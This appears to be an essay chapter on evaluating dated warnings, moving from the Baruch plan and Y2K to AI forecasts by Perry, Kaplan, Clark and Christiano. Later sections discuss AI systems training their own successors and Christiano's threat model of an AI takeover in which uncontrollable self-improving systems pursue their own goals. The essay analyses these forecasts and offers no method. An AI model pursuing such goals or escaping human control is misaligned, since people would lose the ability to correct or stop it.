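In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up the veto. The two sides never agreed, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

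The chance to verify nuclear disarmament is a better candidate for a window that really closed. In 1946 inspectors would mainly have had to look for large factories. Once two hostile states had stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, each could hide enough for several bombs. The Soviet government acknowledged in a disarmament proposal of May 1955 that inspectors might be unable to detect such hidden material.

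Even here the date is debatable. In August 1945 Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he may never have been willing to accept Baruch's terms, in which case the window was never open. Or it may have closed only in the early 1950s, when the stocks had grown too large to trace. The window also applied to only one remedy. Governments later agreed to weaker controls, including the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency began after its founding in 1957.

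The people who needed to know the date in advance didn't know it either. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably have one by mid-1953. A diplomat who planned around the most probable date would have counted on four more years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than two months after the estimate.

### The year 2000 computer problem

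The year 2000 computer problem had a deadline that nobody disputed. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 00 as 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how a British shop rejected tinned meat in the 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. In a 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, 70% of computer managers knew about the problem, but only 8% of the organisations had fully checked their systems. By 1997 auditors were telling companies that they might not approve the accounts of a business that couldn't show its systems would work. In this case the deadline clearly spurred people to act, and by one estimate they spent about $300 billion worldwide.

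When 1 January 2000 passed with only minor trouble, many people decided that the Y2K danger had been invented. Scientific American reported at the time that the officials responsible for the repairs said they had averted it. The argument continues, and both sides have some evidence.

Martyn Thomas, who had led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the year 2000 problem, points to faults that people found beforehand. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999. The security system locked, and nobody could get in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates. Of those, 4%, or about three controllers, would have gone wrong, but Kraft considered every controller critical and had to test them all to find the faulty ones. Another of his examples is weaker because it had nothing to do with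 two-digit dates. An Australian aluminium plant shut down on the last day of 1996 because its software couldn't handle the 366th day of a leap year.

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, belonged to a small group that had expected little trouble from the Y2K bug. In *Y2K*, he argues that most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, except where a failure would be critical. The year 1999 was a good test of the group's view, because the research firm Gartner had suggested that about 30% of failures would happen before 2000, as computers began handling future dates. When 1999 brought no serious incidents, the group correctly predicted that even countries and small businesses that had done almost nothing to prepare would be fine.

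Critics of Y2K spending cite South Korea and Russia, which did little to prepare. But the comparison is imperfect because, as The Conversation points out, software companies distributed their fixes worldwide, which protected even people who had made no effort. Some systems did fail. Newsday mentions problems at more than a dozen nuclear power plants and in American military satellite systems, and gives programmers on standby much of the credit for the quick repairs. That fits Quiggin's advice to fix things when they fail, but it also shows that someone has to be ready to fix them.

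A careful comparison of prepared and unprepared organisations could have narrowed the dispute, but hardly anyone attempted one. Quiggin says the Australian Senate concluded in five pages that $12 billion had been well spent. A US report also described the repairs as a success, but its findings on small businesses matched Quiggin's view. Neither Thomas nor Quiggin is neutral, since Thomas had sold the repairs and Quiggin had publicly bet his reputation against them. They mostly disagree about how much of the money was wasted, since Thomas accepts that some suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades, and Quiggin accepts that critical systems needed fixing.

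### What people can learn when nothing happens

Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure". This is strictly true only of extinction. A famine or a nuclear war would leave many people to record that someone had predicted it, so 48 uneventful deadlines are some evidence against such forecasts. Anyone who checks a forecast of extinction will find that it hasn't happened, whether the danger was large or small. Survival still seems to be evidence about the risk, though some philosophers conclude that it isn't. A person who gave extinction by 2020 a 90% chance surely looks worse now than one who gave it 1%.

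Preventing a disaster also hides evidence of whether the warning was right. Suppose a forecaster has warned of five separate disasters, and every deadline has passed without one. If she is well informed, 30% of her warnings would come true if people ignored them. If she is poorly informed, 3% would. Someone who began by thinking these equally likely, and knew that everyone had ignored her, should now put the chance that she is well informed at 16%. If people had instead acted on every warning and prevented nine disasters in ten, the chance would be 47%, close to the original 50%. How much the five passed deadlines should count against her therefore depends on what people did in response to her warnings.

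Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. Four weeks after Snow's speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, but a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe with one of them. Such accidents make Snow's fear look more reasonable than ten years without an explosion would suggest, though they don't support his certainty.

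False alarms also make the next warning less effective. EcoWatch's *UN Climate Chief* reported that Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, titled a 2024 speech "Two Years to Save the World". Those two years ended in April 2026, and six months later UNEP was still urging governments to act. People who remember the earlier deadlines may well stop listening, but whether the next warning is right depends on the state of the climate.

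In the example where everyone ignored the forecaster, the chance that her next warning is right has fallen from 16.5% to about 7%. Even at 7%, a precaution that would reliably prevent the disaster is worth taking if the disaster would be more than about fourteen times as bad as the burden of the precaution.

The next date problem in computing is due on 19 January 2038. Some systems count the seconds since 1970 in a 32-bit number. The count will then reach its maximum, and their clocks will jump back to 1901. Managers who remember the year 2000 as a false alarm may be slow to pay for repairs, but they can set their systems' clocks forward, as Chrysler did, to find out which ones are affected.

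## Judging a claim that gives a year but no evidence

Many claims about AI give a year, such as 2028 for when the window closes, but no trend, survey or model to examine. The reader still has to decide how far to believe them. A little searching usually turns up more information than the claim contains, and these steps put the search in a sensible order.

1. Find the original wording, including any condition or probability that a headline left out.
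2. Trace the year to its source. The speaker may have calculated it, borrowed it or picked it because it sounded close.
3. Count how many of the people making the claim reached it independently.
4. Look for a mechanism that would make the outcome hard to change, and for the time a remedy would take.
5. Ask what would show the claim to be false, and when.
6. Check the speaker's record on similar claims, and what the speaker gains if people believe this one.
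7. Give the claim a probability.

Even the first retelling can change a claim a good deal. In June 2026 Anthropic published an article about AI that develops its own successors. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that Anthropic wanted all labs, including itself, to prepare for a joint slowdown in case models start to develop their own successors. Someone who read only Nolan's report would think Anthropic wanted everyone to stop immediately.

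### How much a bare assertion is worth

Suppose a reader gives an event a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a speaker assert without evidence that it will happen. The reader should ask how many times likelier the speaker would be to say this if it were true than if it were false. Multiplying the 1 in 1 to 9 by that number gives the new odds.

| How likely the speaker is to make the claim | New probability, starting from 10% |
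|---|---|
| Equally likely whether it is true or false | 10% |
| Twice as likely if it is true | 18% |
| Five times as likely if it is true | 36% |
| Ten times as likely if it is true | 53% |

A campaigner who announces a closing window every year belongs in the first row. Company leaders' predictions may not be much stronger evidence. If 80% of leaders would predict a breakthrough when one was coming, and 60% would predict one to please investors when none was coming, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and a reader who thought the breakthrough had a 10% chance should raise that only to 13%.

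Expert testimony deserves more weight when the speaker has seen something that others can't see, has forecast similar events well, or stands to lose by speaking. For AGI, it is hard to establish that someone has forecast similar events well. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject should count for more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

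If three speakers reach the same conclusion independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the reader's probability would rise from 10% to 47%. If two of them are repeating the first, it would rise only to 18%, the same as for one speaker.

When a company gives no evidence for a claim, a reader should doubt the claim more if the company would probably have published any evidence it had. Suppose a reader thinks there's a 50% chance that a company has good evidence. If the company would publish such evidence 90% of the time, the fact that it hasn't lowers that chance to 9%. If it would publish only 20% of the time, because the data would help competitors, the chance falls only to 44%. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most informative data on how far AI is automating AI research, such as internal productivity figures, belong to the companies. A reader therefore can't conclude much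 from not having seen them.

Confidentiality can also be an excuse, so it helps to know whether any outsider has seen the evidence. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. It didn't say which models, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

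Anthropic had a reason to rely on expectations, since test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. A week earlier, the company had admitted that it once noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But Anthropic stopped METR from publishing some material, including the company's forecasts for future models. METR had seen the full version of Anthropic's August risk report, though, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. The private figures implied a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. That makes the November announcement more believable than a bare assertion, but it doesn't let anyone else check the forecasts.

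### "The window closes in January 2028"

This sentence comes from *Borrowed Time* (Perry, 2025), a web page that Chris Perry of the consultancy Andus Labs published in April 2025 and updated in February 2026. The window he means is the time left "to build human readiness" in businesses, schools and government. He says his concern isn't AI taking over, so anyone who quotes the sentence as a warning about losing control of AI has misread it.

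He doesn't explain why he chose January 2028. He says the forecasts he trusts put superintelligence less than 30 months away, which means by October 2027 if counted from the first version, or by August 2028 if counted from the update. His assessment covers 2025 to 2027, so he may have chosen January 2028 because it is the month after that period ends.

Perry's four sources supply much less independent evidence than their number suggests. The first is a pair of theories about how scientific and technological revolutions unfold, neither of which includes a date for AI. The second is a large collection of interview transcripts from Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The third is forecasts by AI labs, including the three that Musk, Altman and Amodei run. The fourth is *AI 2027*, which he says drew on 25 tabletop exercises with more than 100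 experts. People in such exercises act out a scenario, which doesn't mean they agree with its dates.

The date in *AI 2027* was also the year its authors considered most likely, and Kokotajlo's median was already later. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo argued that AGI could arrive by 2029, and by January 2026 his median was December 2030. Perry updated his page the following month but kept the date of January 2028. His update cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, but that estimate gives little reason to expect the window to close two years earlier.

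Perry does offer a mechanism, that institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves. He says that new school curricula take more than four years to develop and that regulation trails the use of AI by 18 to 24 months. But a curriculum begun on the day he first published would not be ready until 2029, so for schools his window had already closed. A company could adopt the quarterly strategy reviews he recommends as easily in February 2028 as in December 2027. The window does not close in January 2028 for any of his remedies.

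He marks his main prediction for 2025, that AI agents would spread through workplaces, as "confirmed", while admitting that he was wrong about how fast and how evenly they would spread. Speed matters most for a deadline. He also describes the assessment as "not prediction" and names no result that would prove it wrong, though he does concede that organisations would have more time if Gary Marcus is right that AI will solve only a small fraction of certain comprehension tests by 2027. A consultancy that advises on AI also has an interest in clients feeling hurried.

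So a reader who has already taken account of *AI 2027* and the lab leaders' forecasts should leave a 10% probability at about 10%. Perry's best argument, that he would "rather be early and overprepared than late and overwhelmed", doesn't depend on a date and might be right even if the window never closes.

### A decision between 2027 and 2030

In December 2025 the Guardian published an interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. According to Landymore's retelling in *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment*, Kaplan predicted that some time between 2027 and 2030 people will have to choose whether to accept the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves. The years appear in the reporter's words, not in Kaplan's quotations. They are also predictions of when the choice will arrive, so someone who concludes that "we have until 2030" has mistaken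 the start of the window for its end.

Kaplan gave no basis for the range in his quoted remarks, but six months later his company published some of its reasoning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and about twelve hours two years later. On a test of making a small training program run faster, its best model achieved a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

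The evidence on research judgement, which an AI would need to work without people, is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked its Claude models for a better next step. Another copy of Claude judged the best model's step better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic chose only moments when the researchers were doing badly, so the comparison makes the models look better than they would on typical decisions.

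All this suggests that the decision is getting closer, but it doesn't show why it would come between 2027 and 2030. A timeline in the same article gives the date when AI can build its own successor as "20XX?". Anthropic also accepts that progress could stall for lack of chips, electricity or a new idea, though it thinks this unlikely. Kaplan likewise conceded to the Guardian, "Maybe the best AI ever is the AI that we have right now".

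Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, has given a more definite version. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. His forecast isn't independent support for Kaplan's, since both men work for the same company and presumably see the same data, but anyone will be able to score it in January 2029.

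Kaplan's own record is too vague to help much. Kaplan (2023) told US senators in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that AI's impact might rival that of the industrial revolution and could start to arrive "perhaps in the coming decade". His later range fits that statement, but so would almost any other. His company's record is mixed. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Anthropic says that fourteen months later, in May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. That figure doesn't confirm that even Anthropic had reached 90% by then, and it is lower than the "pretty much 100%" that Boris Cherny claimed in January.

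Kaplan's employer, Anthropic, also has a large stake in what people believe about this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, registers shares for sale to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Kaplan was therefore partly describing a decision that his company intends to face, which gives him unusual knowledge of the timing but also a reason to make it sound near.

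Landymore objects that predictions of doom are a form of hype in the AI industry. They can be, but ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", a warning that seems unlikely to help sell shares. The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, however, because companies list every serious risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

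A checkable version of Kaplan's claim would be that, by the end of 2030, a leading company has an AI that could develop its successor without people. Suppose a reader gave this a 40% chance before the interview. If someone in Kaplan's position would say what he said 90% of the time when the claim was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the reader's estimate should rise to 50%. The test results that Anthropic published later can move the estimate further, but that change would be based on the results and not on Kaplan's word. He gave no probability that the decision, once taken, would be irreversible.

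### A high risk of takeover within three years

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 with what he called his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and running the world, with people no more able to stop them than one person could stop the US military. He gave further figures that evening and in an interview published a week later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

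| What he predicted | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover: "something like a coin flip" | Three years | AI development continues as fast as possible |
| Takeover: "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | One year | None |
| Takeover: "significantly more than a 10% risk" | One year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much |
| Superintelligence: "maybe a 1/3 chance" | One year | Development doesn't slow |

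The news reports drew on different rows. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) used the second row, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) used the first and kept its condition. Both are accurate, though a reader might think Christiano had changed his mind. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", goes further than the opening of the lecture. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover, and he gave a takeover only about a 50% chance at full speed. He also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, but the most likely of many causes can still have a chance well below 50%.

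His figures are consistent with each other and with his remark that much of the risk comes later. If the risk at full speed is 15% in the first year, it has to be about 23% in each of the next two to reach 50% over three years.

Unlike Perry, Christiano describes a mechanism that could close a window. He expects self-improving AI to become uncontrollable at some point. By then, slowing down would be dangerous because the labs' security is so poor that a rival could steal the models and carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take six to twelve months. If that work takes the full year and nobody slows down, his own figures imply about a one in three chance that superintelligence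 arrives first.

Constantin says his view changed partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and partly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027 mainly because of the same METR report, so treating the two warnings as independent counts METR's evidence twice.

Christiano has more credibility than most people who issue such warnings. Sarma and colleagues cite his 2018 work as the standard case for gradual, visible progress, and he thought a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad less likely than Yudkowsky did, who won their bet. So he doesn't habitually expect things too soon. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and a halt to work on algorithms would not suit OpenAI's business, although he said he was speaking as a private citizen. But he also runs a research centre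 devoted to AI alignment, which will seem more important if people share his fears. He admitted that few people agree with him about stopping.

If there has been no takeover by November 2029, that won't refute him. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 5% would have given this outcome a 95% chance, and someone who said 50% would have given it 50%, so it would favour the sceptic by only 1.9 to one, and only if nobody had slowed AI development in the meantime. The one-year forecast of superintelligence can be checked sooner, but it is a weak test because he thinks it will probably not come true.

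A reader who gave takeover by then a 5% chance should move to 14% if Christiano were three times as likely to give such a warning in a world heading for takeover as in one that isn't. If the reader has already taken account of METR's report and the mathematical results, a ratio of 1.5 may be fairer, which gives 7%. Moving to Christiano's 50% on his word alone would take a ratio of 19. These ratios are guesses, but writing one down at least shows the reader what adopting his number would require.

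### Acting before anyone knows

A reader may be left with a probability anywhere from a few per cent to a half, which is precise enough for many decisions. Suppose a government could train a team of AI inspectors for $10 million. If it waits a year, the window may close, which would cost $200 million. If the window stays open, officials will have learned by then whether they need inspectors. They think there is a 30% chance that they will need them.

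| Chance that the window closes during the year | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| 1% | $5.0 million |
| 2% | $6.9 million |
| 4% | $10.9 million |
| 10% | $22.7 million |
| 18% | $38.5 million |

Acting now costs $10 million in every row, so it is the better choice whenever the chance is above about 3.6%. If an assertion leads an official to raise her estimate from 10% to 18%, she would still act now, but raising it from 2% to 4% would change her decision from waiting to acting. If the inspectors cost $50 million, waiting would be cheaper in every row. The example also assumes that inspectors trained now would be ready in time and would prevent all of the harm. Otherwise, the government could spend the money and still suffer the loss.

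Perry writes that the harm from moving too soon is "measured in resources" and the harm from moving too late is "measured in people". Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning, taken far enough, can justify almost any precaution. Acting too soon also has less visible harms, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or research that nobody starts. The comparison should include these harms, even though they are harder to measure than inspectors' salaries.

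When an action can't be undone, waiting has value because it keeps the choice open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for the development of wild land. Suppose a valley is worth 20 if developed now, and is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing if left alone. If the choice must be made now, building is better, because leaving the valley alone is worth only 15 on average. But if people will know the true value next year, and a year's delay costs the developer 2, it is better to wait and then choose. Half the time they will leave the valley alone and get 30, and half the time they will build and get 18, for an average of 24.

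For AI, the same argument sometimes supports delay and sometimes supports early action. It favours holding back a powerful model's weights for a few months, since the developer can release them later but can't recall them. It favours early action when an option will otherwise expire. Governments can't choose a coordinated slowdown in 2028 if nobody has worked out by then how to verify one, so the preparation Anthropic called for in June would make that choice possible without committing anyone to it. Axios describes a cheaper form of preparation, an Anthropic proposal for a "fire drill" in which company boards and governments would rehearse their decisions in an intelligence explosion. But preparation can also close off choices, because the money spent on it is gone and a permanent agency or strict licensing law may be hard to abolish if the danger turns out to be small.

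Officials can also decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend observable triggers, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They say either should lead planners who had assumed a late arrival to revise that assumption. These triggers need to be defined as carefully as any other milestone. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's code passed 50% some time ago, but writing code is only one part of research.

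The two examples are prompts to think again. Sarma and colleagues advise against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because AI has already reached thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional examinations, without any dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

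They would also use different evidence for different policies. Security measures should be based on AI's demonstrated abilities, before companies start selling it, and planned for the earlier of the plausible dates. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs and wages are visible, provided governments have already built the systems to deliver it, which takes years. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

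### Deadlines that change what they predict

A predicted date can affect events once enough people believe it. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The whole industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Shared dates can help people plan research, factories and safety work together.

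Claims that give a year but no evidence can also speed up a race. Two companies might each want to spend six months testing a new system. If each thinks the other is years behind, both have time for the tests. If both believe that someone will build self-improving AI by 2028 and that the first to do so will win, each has a reason to skip the tests and to expect the other to skip them. The technology then arrives sooner and with less testing, even if 2028 was a guess.

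Belief in an early date can push companies to hurry and campaigners to demand a halt, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Mowshowitz infers from the share filing that Anthropic believes it must close the loop to survive, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, whose signatories see the same race as a reason to stop.

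Forecasts are also hard to score because they can affect what happens. If self-improving AI arrives in 2028, the people who named that year will look well informed, although their forecasts may have helped to bring it about. If the forecasts alarm governments enough to stop it, the same people will look wrong.
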